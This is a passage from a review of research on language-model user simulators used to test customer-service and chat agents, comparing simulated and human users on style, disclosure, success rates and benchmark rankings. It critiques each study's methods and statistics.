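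Stronger chatbots were not reliably better simulators. Within the GPT series, the index rose with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences, but other families didn't consistently follow this pattern. Claude-Opus-4, for example, scored below the older Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Naous and colleagues had suspected something similar from a handful of models, and this comparison of 31 models is better evidence. It supports the conclusion that general ability doesn't reliably predict good simulation, but not that it makes simulation worse.

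### Politeness, disclosure and patience

Simulated and real customers differ most in how they write. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0 percent of people's messages but only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people (14.6 against 7.3 percent), even when its instruction left nothing to be unsure about. UserLM-8B instead overused words of certainty like "definitely", which appeared in 10.6 percent of its messages and 1.0 percent of people's. It also included 4.8 identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

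In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." It added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for handling the return. The simulated customer finished in three turns and the participant took eight. Zhou and colleagues use the pair to illustrate both style and early disclosure. The difference in style is clear, but the pair is weaker evidence of early disclosure, because both customers gave the same name and postcode when asked. The agent then found the order for GPT-4o but ran into an authentication error with the participant, which caused some of the extra turns.

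Real and simulated customers also differed in how they handled trouble. In an airline task, the agent pulled up a reservation that didn't match the trip, and the human participant answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, said it wasn't sure which reservation was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the one the agent had found. Across all tasks, GPT-4o pivoted in 19.1 percent of its messages and people in 8.4 percent. People were also more accusatory than any of the simulators. Open emotion was rare in both groups. In the subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini and people each used emotional words in 1.3 percent of their messages.

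### Success rates and ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in 77.8 percent of conversations with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information, cooperating after errors and never losing patience. In the airline exchange, a simulated customer would calmly accept the agent's next offer after being refused a change.

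The four models trained to imitate people, including UserLM-8B, had the opposite effect and lowered the agent's success rate below 63.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions rather than to greater realism. That fits the tests by Gul and colleagues, in which UserLM-8B left out more than half of a seven-part request. But human participants can misread instructions too, and the agent then fails for a reason that would not arise with customers who know what they want. Such mistakes may account for part of the 14-point difference between people and the most favourable simulator.

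When surveyed about the same conversations, GPT-5.1, whose Eval score is about average, also rated the agent more favorably than the participants did. Its ratings were higher by 55 percent of the scale's length for human-likeness and by 18 percent for the overall rating. It was more willing to use the agent again, and was slightly stricter than people only about whether the agent had completed the task.

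A simulator's leniency changes the ranking of agents only if it is more lenient with some agents than with others. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing methods for evaluating simulators failed to detect the bias.

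τ-bench's own reward, based on the final database, also disagreed with participants. They considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures. Among the conversations it counted as successes, they judged 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful, which leaves about 67 percent. So the reward gave almost no indication of what the participant thought. The distributions of their ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and the other qualities were also nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

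Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward misses what users care about. It does, but that doesn't make the reward wrong. A customer can't see the database and may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order or broken a rule in the customer's favour. When the agent correctly refused a request because of company policy, participants could mark the task as not completed, and 81 percent of these conversations had a reward of 1. An evaluation of a customer-service agent needs both the reward, which is meant to measure whether the agent did the right thing, and the survey, which measures how the conversation seemed to the customer.

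### Can a better prompt close the gap?

If simulators are too polite and forthcoming, a developer might prompt them to be less so. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 25 airline and 25 retail tasks. In a new prompt, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
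|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages (%) | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in first two messages (%) | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Messages expressing uncertainty (%) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Messages with a dash (%) | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Messages with emotional words (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Messages with a pivot (%) | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Error reaction (D4) | – | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| ECE | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
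| USI | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-5-mini became less polite and disclosed less at the start, as intended. It also became too uncertain and used fewer emotional words, despite the instruction to show frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Most of the drop comes from error reaction, the least stable component. The Dice score for emotional words fell from 100 to 70 because the rate went from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. If each conversation had about eight user messages, the number of emotional messages in the whole experiment fell from about five to three. This alone would lower the USI by about 1.7 points. The larger calibration error is more worrying because it means the agent's success rates moved further from those with people. The experiment is good evidence that this prompt didn't help overall, but it tested only one model and one prompt, so a better prompt might still help. The evolved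 personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* brought simulated customers much closer to people on that paper's own measure.

### Role-play, word counts and averages

The participants in this study were playing customers, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge differs from having a genuine need. Someone who doesn't own a faulty air purifier has less reason to be angry about it, so real customers may be even less patient than the index assumes. On the other hand, people paid to complete a task may write tersely because they want to finish. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey carefully. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had approved. The screening may have removed some careless or uncooperative participants who resembled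 real customers, which would make the gap between simulated and real users look smaller than it is.

Counting words and patterns is a crude way to measure behaviour, since a message with a dash isn't necessarily formal and "instead" doesn't always signal a change of plan. Zhou and colleagues say they intend the counts as transparent indicators, and they checked the finding on style with a separate classifier, which labelled 70 percent of the default simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52 percent of people's. They offer no such check for error reaction, and they concede that they counted emotional and accusatory messages anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The agent failed more often with people than with most simulators, so people may have had more to complain about.

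The index also compares averages. Suppose half of real customers never used a polite word and the other half used one in 30 percent of their messages. A simulator whose customers all used one in 15 percent of their messages would get a perfect Dice score without resembling either half. For this reason, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* also checks whether each simulated conversation preserves the particular user's goals, constraints and persona. Zhou and colleagues say they chose only three participants per task to cover more tasks and models, and that their results support aggregate comparisons more than conclusions about single tasks.

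Finally, the human results come from one agent and one population. To test whether the agent mattered, Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations for five of the simulators with Gemini-3.1-Pro in place of GPT-5.2. The simulators' ranking stayed the same, except that GPT-4o overtook GPT-5-mini. However, no participants talked to the new agent, so the comparison still used people's conversations with GPT-5.2. All participants lived in the United States, 89 percent reported English as their primary language, and 66 percent were White. Zhou and colleagues note that politeness and reactions to errors may differ elsewhere.

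### Four countries and two dialects

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play τ-bench's retail customers. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. They first varied the simulator on all 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator could therefore raise the agent's score by almost 9 points. The exact difference is uncertain, because each simulator had only three runs and the results with both Claude models varied by more than 3 points. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen τ-bench during training, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the effect of that exposure from the effect of its greater ability.

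The comparison with people used 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o had attempted every retail task five times with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer, and the 18 included three tasks from each success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent). Each participant completed four tasks. American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and were divided into three age groups. Participants in other countries were between 18 and 34. Most groups had about 40 people.

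The agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations with American participants and 50 percent of those with the simulator. The 50 percent rate follows from how the tasks were chosen. The overall rates are close because differences in opposite directions partly cancel, but the calibration error is 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0 percent of the time.

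Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones. Some of this pattern would appear even if people and simulators behaved identically. A task that the agent solves 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of failing in all five original runs, which would put it in the hardest group. The success rate on such tasks would tend to rise above zero in new conversations, even with the same simulator. The calibration error therefore includes some chance variation from the original five runs, and a second set of simulator runs with the same prompt would show how much.

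The comparison between groups of people is sounder, because they all worked from the same pool of tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
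| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 11.2 points less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, it was almost 19 points, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant. Simulating only an average customer would hide the differences by dialect and age, and the agent's success rates with simulated customers were closest to its rates with White speakers of Standard American English. Dialect may not be the cause, because the two American groups also differed in race, and the analysis didn't test which features of the messages made the agent fail.

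Several of the behavioural differences match those that Zhou and colleagues found. Simulated customers used polite words in 39.2 percent of their messages, compared with 19.9 percent for people, and asked questions about twice as often. However, the average message was about the same length (13.4 words for the simulator, 11 to 15 for the groups of people). Two studies with different agents and participants have now found that simulated users are excessively polite, whereas the difference in length seems to depend on the set-up.

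Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent in 48.9 percent of cases and the user in 40.0 percent. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5 percent and the user in 62.2 percent. They interpret the user errors as the ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance that people naturally bring to a conversation. Real customers do forget details and express themselves badly, but a customer with a real order would be less likely to leave out half of a request than a participant following written instructions. These counts therefore strengthen the suspicion that human success rates on τ-bench are somewhat too low, including the 63.6 percent that Zhou and colleagues measured.

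Changes to the prompt again had mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the simulator a local name and city, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, stayed about the same for Nigeria and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because they re-sorted the 18 tasks by difficulty after each prompt change.

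### Customers with their own money at stake

In both studies, participants received instructions on what to want. The airline customer accepts a cancellation because the task includes it as a fallback, so neither a participant nor a simulator has to decide whether to accept. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines customers making a real decision. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service to find partners for their adult children. Payment records show that 793 of the parents bought the service.

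Chen had the simulator write single messages rather than whole conversations. At three points in each real conversation (after 30, 60 and 90 percent of the customer's messages), a model received the conversation so far and a profile of the customer, and wrote the customer's next message. This method, called teacher forcing, ensures that the real and simulated customers respond to the same history. An LLM judge then assigned the real and simulated messages each to one of five stages, which were resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The bias is the simulated stage minus the real one, so a positive value means that the simulated customer seemed more interested in buying than the real one.

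In 374 conversations, with Claude as the simulator, the average bias was 0.40 for customers who never bought and 0.09 for those who did. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked, "How much?" Among the non-buyers, 25.1 percent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones, while the share at the considering stage was 21.9 percent in the real conversations and 40.1 percent in the simulated ones. The share at the deciding stage was 4.3 percent in both, so the simulation did not add purchases.

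Chen calls this the disengagement deficit and measures it as the difference in bias between the two groups, which is 0.30. Using a DeepSeek simulator gave a similar difference (0.33), as did using a DeepSeek judge (0.35). Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The bias fell to 0.10 for non-buyers but became −0.19 for buyers, so the difference was still 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to resist but not which users should resist, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

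This conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator would show such a difference. Suppose that half of the customers with a certain history later buy. The buyers' next messages are at stage 3 on average, and the non-buyers' are at stage 1. A simulator that reproduced this mixture exactly would average stage 2, so its bias would be +1 for non-buyers and −1 for buyers, a difference of 2, although nobody could tell its messages from real ones. Chen argues that the simulator doesn't lack information because it has the same history as the customer, but customers also know things they haven't mentioned, such as what they can afford, and these affect both their next message and whether they buy.

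A fairer test is the average bias across all customers, which would be zero for a perfect simulator. When buyers and non-buyers are weighted by their shares of the full data, where about 72 percent did not buy, the average bias is 0.31 for the original simulator and about 0.02 for the instructed one. The original simulator was clearly too interested, and the instruction removed almost all of the average error. What remained may be no more than the difference that any simulator would show if it couldn't know the outcome in advance. An average can still hide errors in particular conversations. For instance, the original simulator's small bias for buyers combines overestimates at the first two points (0.20 and 0.28) with an underestimate at the last (−0.20).

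Chen's analysis of sales tactics avoids the problem because it groups messages by what the agent had just done, not by what the customer did later. After a sales pitch, 45.3 percent of real customers' messages were at the considering stage, compared with 75.2 percent of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 percent. When the agent pushed for a purchase, simulated customers also resisted less often than real ones (10.7 against 18.9 percent). A company that tested its sales agent on this simulator would overestimate how well pressure works. The analysis covers only the original prompt, not the one that allowed the customer to lose interest.

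The study has one author and uses data from one platform, where parents may prefer indirect refusals. No human annotator checked the judge's labels, so the judge may have mistaken some brief replies for resistance. The second judge makes this less likely but could make the same mistake. The study also tests less than its title suggests. It compares messages only at points where the real customer wrote back, so it measures resistance in the next message and not whether a simulated customer would eventually stop replying. Chen expects the error to grow over a full simulated conversation but did not run one.

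## What do simulator benchmarks measure, and why do their rankings differ?

The User-Sim Index combines style, disclosure, success rates and survey answers in one score. Other benchmarks focus on one standard, and a simulator can do well by one standard and badly by another. A researcher could judge the simulated airline customer who writes "just cancel it" by whether the line sounds human, whether the customer's conversations lead to the same ratings of the agent as real customers give, whether the customer would have reacted differently to a less helpful agent, or whether the instructions allowed a cancellation.

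### Agreement with people's ratings

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tests whether simulated users lead to the same judgments of an assistant as real ones. Its dataset contains 909 conversations between 107 people and nine language models, 450 in maths tutoring and 459 in document writing. Participants chose a maths problem or a document topic, talked to an assistant for more than 20 minutes on average, and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. They also submitted a solution or rated the finished document.

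GPT-4o then played each of these users in a new conversation. In the baseline, its prompt contained the user's task and an instruction to reason before each message. In other versions, the prompt also included a profile that GPT-4o had extracted from the real conversation. A profile could cover what the user knew or preferred, how they wrote, and how they interacted, including whether they asked for clarification. In tutoring, the best profile shortened the average message from 89.5 words to 23.5, while people averaged 15.5.

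GPT-4o also rated the assistant in every simulated conversation. Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant and a difficulty level or document type. They compared the human and simulated averages using Spearman's ρ, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Profiles raised ρ from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. In tutoring, a profile of interaction style alone worked best, while writing benefited from the full profile.

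Averaging was necessary because individual experiences varied widely. Among 34 pairs of participants who tackled the same problem with the same assistant, 29 gave different ratings, and in 12 pairs only one person reached the correct answer. GPT-4o's imperfect agreement with human raters also limits the result. When it rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at ρ = 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. The 0.77 in tutoring is therefore close to the best we could expect from this rater, even with perfect simulated users.

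The writing correlation depends largely on two weak models, so it doesn't show that simulated users can separate assistants of similar quality. People rated most of the assistants about equally and gave lower ratings only to the two Phi-3 models, small models from Microsoft. If the six groups with these models came last in the human ratings, a simulator that put the same six last but otherwise ordered the groups at random would already reach a ρ of about 0.52 on average. This matters because Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, and the top ten had interaction scores between 8.96 and 9.10 in writing.

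The profiles may also contain information about the assistant. If a tutor confused its student, the student probably asked for more clarification, and GPT-4o would include this habit in the profile. The simulated student would then ask the same tutor for clarification partly because the real one had. Dou and colleagues avoided this problem when they ranked 18 assistants by giving every assistant the same set of profiles, but they had no human ratings to check that ranking against. Their correlations are good evidence that profiles improve simulation, and they support using simulated users to detect large differences in average quality, but not to predict how a particular person would rate a conversation.

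### Human-likeness

*MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the simulated user's messages with those of real people, and deliberately ignores how well the assistant does. It uses 795 English conversations from four public collections. ChatbotArena and OASST1 contain general chat, while ClariQ and QULAC contain searches in which the user answers clarifying questions. A language model summarised each user's goal and manner, and a simulator played the user from this summary. The assistant had access to the original conversation and kept its replies close to it, so the simulator faced much the same situations as the real user.

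Three of the six metrics measure variety of vocabulary. One is the average share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 tokens, and another estimates how many different words a random sample of 42 tokens would contain. The third, Yule's K, measures repetition:

K = 10⁴ · (Σ i² · V_i − N) / N²,

where N is the number of tokens and V_i is the number of different words that occur exactly i times. In "Cancel it, just cancel it", two words occur twice and one occurs once, so K is 10⁴ · (9 − 5)/25, or 1,600. Five different words would give 0. Hathidara and colleagues convert each score into a number of standard deviations from the human average on the same collection. The best result is therefore 0, because more variety than people show is also a mismatch.

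The other three metrics use an LLM judge. In GTEval, the judge rates how similar a simulated conversation is to the real one, from 0 to 1. In pairwise indistinguishability, it gets both conversations without labels and picks the one whose user sounds more human. In Rubric-and-Reason, it gets only the simulated conversation and decides whether the user seems realistic according to a written rubric. Hathidara and colleagues also have the judge compare conversations with themselves, to see what scores it gives when there is no difference.

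With Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet were the most human-like simulators on all four collections, and GPT-5 was among the weakest. Comparing vocabulary gave different results. Claude-4-Sonnet used a more varied vocabulary than people did on ClariQ, but all the general-purpose models used a less varied vocabulary than people did on QULAC.

Claude-4-Sonnet's high rank is hard to interpret because it was also the judge. When Hathidara and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the simulator and changed the judge, its GTEval score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest score. The original judge's scores correlated with human annotators' at 0.61 to 0.70 for GTEval and 0.53 to 0.67 for the pairwise test, but each correlation was calculated within a single simulator's conversations. If the judge gave every Claude-4-Sonnet conversation the same bonus,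 these correlations would not change, so they can't rule out that the judge favours some simulators over others.

Another problem with the pairwise metric is that Hathidara and colleagues treat higher win rates as better. A judge that can't distinguish a simulated user from a real one should pick each about half the time. (Dou and colleagues avoid this mistake in their own Turing test by measuring the distance from 50 percent in either direction.) In one experiment on ClariQ, Claude-4-Sonnet's win rate over real users rose from 62.0 to 83.8 percent when it received only a short topic instead of the full description. A judge that picks the simulated user 84 percent of the time can evidently tell the two apart, and the simulator fits the judge's criteria for human writing better than real users do. In the same experiment, similarity to the particular user fell from 0.213 to 0.189, so the win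 rate rose even though the simulator became less like the user it was supposed to imitate.

A good result on MirrorBench is evidence that a simulator's messages suit an ordinary English conversation. It doesn't show that the simulator could hold such a conversation on its own, because the original transcript guides the assistant throughout.

### Reaction to a worse assistant

Simulators often have to test assistants that differ from those in their training data. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) therefore examine how a simulator's behaviour changes when the assistant does. They recruited 897 people to shop for clothes with an assistant that recommends products, and collected 4,146 conversations. The software randomly assigned about 80 percent of the shopping tasks to a good assistant and the rest to a bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched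 the catalogue with incomplete information. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn.

People's average frustration was 0.06 with the good recommender and 0.16 with the bad one, while their average satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Because people were randomly assigned to a recommender, these differences must be due to the recommenders or to chance. A simulated shopper could match people's average frustration with the bad recommender but be just as frustrated with the good one, and so show no reaction to bad service.

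Meshi and colleagues call their test counterfactual validation. They gave the simulator human conversations with only the good recommender, had it talk to the bad one, and compared the change in its behaviour with the change in people's. They tested two simulators based on Gemini models this way. One was fine-tuned on the human conversations, and the other retrieved the three most similar conversations before each message to use as examples. A third simulator had only a prompt, which told it to quit if it became too annoyed.

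The two simulators with human data became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in *ConvApparel*, a Google Research article about the study, that the prompted one mostly stayed polite and patient. In a reverse test, a simulator that retrieved conversations with the bad recommender also adapted to the good one. These results suggest that examples of real shoppers teach a model something about how people respond to service, as well as how they write.

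The study's measure of frustration is weaker than its design. A simulator has no feelings to report, so Meshi and colleagues used an LLM judge to infer frustration from the text. The judge's inferences correlated only weakly with participants' own reports (0.17 by Kendall's τ, another rank correlation). Human observers did no better against those reports (0.12), but they agreed much more with the judge (0.49). The judge therefore measures how frustrated a shopper seems to an observer. It also exaggerated the difference between the recommenders. The experiment supports the claim that a simulator's visible behaviour changes in the right direction when service gets worse in this way. It didn't include a verbose, repetitive or pushy agent, which might provoke a different reaction.

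### Obedience to the assigned role

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checks whether the simulator followed its instructions and doesn't compare simulators with people. It uses 375 tasks from the current version of τ²-Bench, in telecom, airline, retail and banking. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria, each supported by a quotation from the simulator's instructions, and GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user.

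The resulting User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of conversations in which the simulator met every criterion:

UFS = (1/N) Σ_i Π_j c_ij,

where N is the number of conversations and c_ij is 1 if the simulator met criterion j in conversation i, and 0 otherwise. The airline customer might have to wait for the agent to ask for the user ID, request a flight on the same day, and accept a cancellation only after a refusal. If the customer gives the ID too early, the whole conversation scores 0. The average task has 5.7 criteria, so a simulator that met each one 95 percent of the time, independently, would score only about 75 percent.

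GPT-5.5 was the agent in every conversation, and seven models played the user. The table gives averages over the four domains.

| Simulator | Agent's task reward (%) | UFS (%) | Cost per conversation (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7 | 84.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0 | 75.9 | 1.5 |
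| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 | 1.4 |

Changing only the simulator moved the agent's average reward by as much as 15.2 points, or 7.6 if GPT-5.4-mini is excluded. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. For example, the data don't reliably separate Gemma-31B from Gemini-3.5-Flash, though Jain and Sandhu recommend the first to developers who need a UFS of 84 percent and the second to those who need 86. Gemma-31B's lower cost is a better reason to choose it.

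In 24.4 percent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken at least one criterion. The most common breach was premature disclosure, with 480 cases. Every simulator was instructed to withhold information until the agent asked for it, but Qwen3.6-35B opened one telecom conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without each kind of breach, separately for each simulator and domain. The agent's success rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average when the simulator abandoned or changed its goal, but only 4.3 points lower when it disclosed information too early. In more than half of the comparisons, the success rate was higher with early disclosure. Some of this may reflect which tasks invite early disclosure, since the breaches were not randomly assigned.

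In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the simulator volunteered information early. The task reward does not capture this difference, which matters when testing whether an agent can find out what it needs. In telecom, GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.7 percent of the time with both Sonnet-4-6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, although their UFS was 47.4 and 73.7 percent, respectively.

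Obedience also involves more than one ability. When Jain and Sandhu removed the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B dropped from fourth to last. Across the seven simulators, disclosure scores had almost no correlation with scores on the other criteria (0.07). A developer should therefore look at the types of breach as well as the total.

The grader misses some breaches. In telecom, a program can check whether the customer changed the required phone settings, and 54 of 658 conversations lacked a required change. In 23 of these, the simulator still passed every criterion. Counting the missed changes would shift each simulator's telecom score by 0.9 to 7.0 points but leave the ranking unchanged. In Jain and Sandhu's manual check, one reviewer looked at ten tasks and 50 further criteria and judgments.

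A high UFS is evidence that the test ran as its designers intended. It can't show which reward in the table is closest to the agent's success with real customers, because no people took part. Jain and Sandhu themselves warn against reading the score as a measure of realism.

### Why one simulator can rank both high and low

UserLM-8B is the clearest example of conflicting results. It writes far more naturally than prompted GPT-4o in tests by Naous and colleagues, but Zhou and colleagues score it at 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and GPT-4o at 71.2. GPT-4o leads by 33.6 points on information pattern and 17.8 on clarification. Each component counts for a sixth of the index, so these two account for 8.6 of the 9.2 points between the models. The models are almost tied on communication style, and UserLM-8B leads by 7.6 points on reaction to errors.

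Naous and colleagues tested naturalness on ordinary chatbot conversations, where users rarely have an order number to give. In τ-bench, UserLM-8B puts almost twice as many identifiers in each message as people do. An extra order number doesn't make a message look machine-written, but it lowers the information score. UserLM-8B can therefore be better at sounding like a person even if it is worse at dealing with customer service the way a person would.

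Two benchmarks meant to measure human-likeness may use detectors with different training. MirrorBench uses general-purpose judges, which often rated simulated users as human as real ones. Meshi and colleagues instead trained a discriminator on conversations by people and by their own three simulators. It reached 99 percent accuracy and gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A simple classifier based on single words and pairs of words reached 92 percent, while a language model not trained on these conversations reached only 57 percent.

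In a further test, Meshi and colleagues trained one discriminator only on the prompted simulator's conversations and another only on the fine-tuned simulator's. The first gave the fine-tuned simulator an average 0.963 probability of being human, and the second gave it 0.000. A human-likeness score therefore means little unless we know which simulated conversations the discriminator was trained on. A trained discriminator also isn't always the better choice for ranking. When every simulator scores close to zero, the scores show that none is indistinguishable from people, but not which is closest.

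#### A metric that shares its features with a method

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) has the largest side-by-side comparison of methods. Their method, CUE (calibrated user embeddings), converts a conversation into a vector, then turns that vector into written instructions for a simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller compared CUE with several earlier methods on τ²-Bench, using 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They measured how human the simulated users seemed and, separately, whether the agent succeeded and failed as it had with people.

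One of the earlier methods was the evolutionary search for personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*. Kantharuban and Mueller's first measure of naturalness is a classifier based on the same 19 message features that this search uses to score its personas. They also ran the search on their evaluation tasks, and they acknowledge that both choices favour the evolved personas. The following results use Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator. In the second column, 0 means that an LLM judge couldn't tell simulated users from real ones, and 0.5 means it always could.

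| User | Human probability, 19 features | Distance from chance, LLM judge | Agent's success rate (%) | Failures due to the user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | – | 0.38 | 40 | 9 |
| Evolved personas | 0.89 | 0.17 | 27 | 88 |
| RealUserSim profiles | 0.28 | 0.32 | 29 | 83 |
| CUE | 0.57 | 0.14 | 73 | 16 |
| People | – | – | 61 | 21 |

CUE's evolved personas have a huge lead on the features that the search optimised, but only a slight lead with the LLM judge, which read the conversations. Testing on the same features that the search optimised therefore exaggerates the personas' advantage, but doesn't create all of it. The evolved personas also did best with the judge when the base model was GPT 5.4 Mini or Llama 3.1 8B.

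Their low success rate is a more serious problem. GPT-5.2 succeeded with 61 percent of people but only 27 percent of the customers with evolved personas, and an LLM-assisted analysis attributed 88 percent of the failures to the simulated customer. Some evolved personas withhold an order number, which may look human in each message but prevent the agent from finishing the task. A developer who chose a simulator by the first column would seriously underestimate the agent.

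A method doesn't always score highest on its own metric. Kantharuban and Mueller also used the five-part comparison that Zhu and colleagues designed for RealUserSim, in which a judge decides whether a simulated user matches a particular person. RealUserSim scored 0.42 to CUE's 0.33 with GPT 5.4 Mini, but 0.14 to CUE's 0.38 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. In this test, RealUserSim's profiles lacked the quotations they normally include, while CUE could retrieve examples from other people's conversations.

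Kantharuban and Mueller were also testing their own method, and when CUE imitated a person, it had access to that person's finished conversation, which could have given it hints about the outcome. However, a version that invented new users without access to those conversations came just as close to the human success rate, so such hints can't explain the overall result. CUE's advantage also depended on the base model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the agent succeeded 40 percent of the time when the simulator had no persona, which was closer to the human rate than the result for any persona method or trained user model. Adding a persona can therefore make the test less accurate even as it makes the customer sound more human.

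A simulated conversation can also score close to a human one on interaction quality but not on the quality of the finished work. Kantharuban and Mueller applied CUE and RealUserSim to the writing tasks from SimulatorArena, with GPT 5.4 Mini as the simulator. On a scale of 1 to 10, an LLM judge's scores for interaction quality differed from those of the matching human conversations by 1.33 points for CUE and 1.39 for RealUserSim, about as much as two people with the same task differed. For the quality of the finished document, the differences were 2.21 for CUE and 5.80 for RealUserSim, while two people differed by at most 1.48.

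#### The same model in different tests

UserLM-8B's results in this comparison were even more divided than on the User-Sim Index. When the methods had to invent users, the 19-feature classifier gave it an average human probability of 0.56, the highest of any Llama-based simulator. But the LLM judge could nearly always identify it (0.41), and the agent succeeded in only 22 percent of conversations with it.

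This 22 percent is difficult to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' results, which also came from GPT-5.2 as the agent on almost the same tasks. They found a calibration error of 0.140 for UserLM-8B. This error averages the absolute differences within groups of tasks, so the overall success rate must have been within 14 points of the human rate of 63.6 percent, which means GPT-5.2 succeeded about half the time or more. Kantharuban and Mueller used the newer τ²-Bench and their own software for passing the task to the model, and neither study shows which change mattered. A simulator's published score depends on the whole set-up, and the difference between two set-ups can be larger than the difference between two models.

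USP, a Llama model that another group fine-tuned to simulate users, had similarly mixed results. On MirrorBench, it beat several much larger models in two of the three judge-based tests on all four collections. On τ²-Bench, the LLM judge almost always recognised it, and the agent succeeded in 7 to 14 percent of conversations. MirrorBench requires plausible messages in a chat that stays on course, while a simulated customer on τ²-Bench has to remember the task's details, provide them when needed and recognise when the task is complete.

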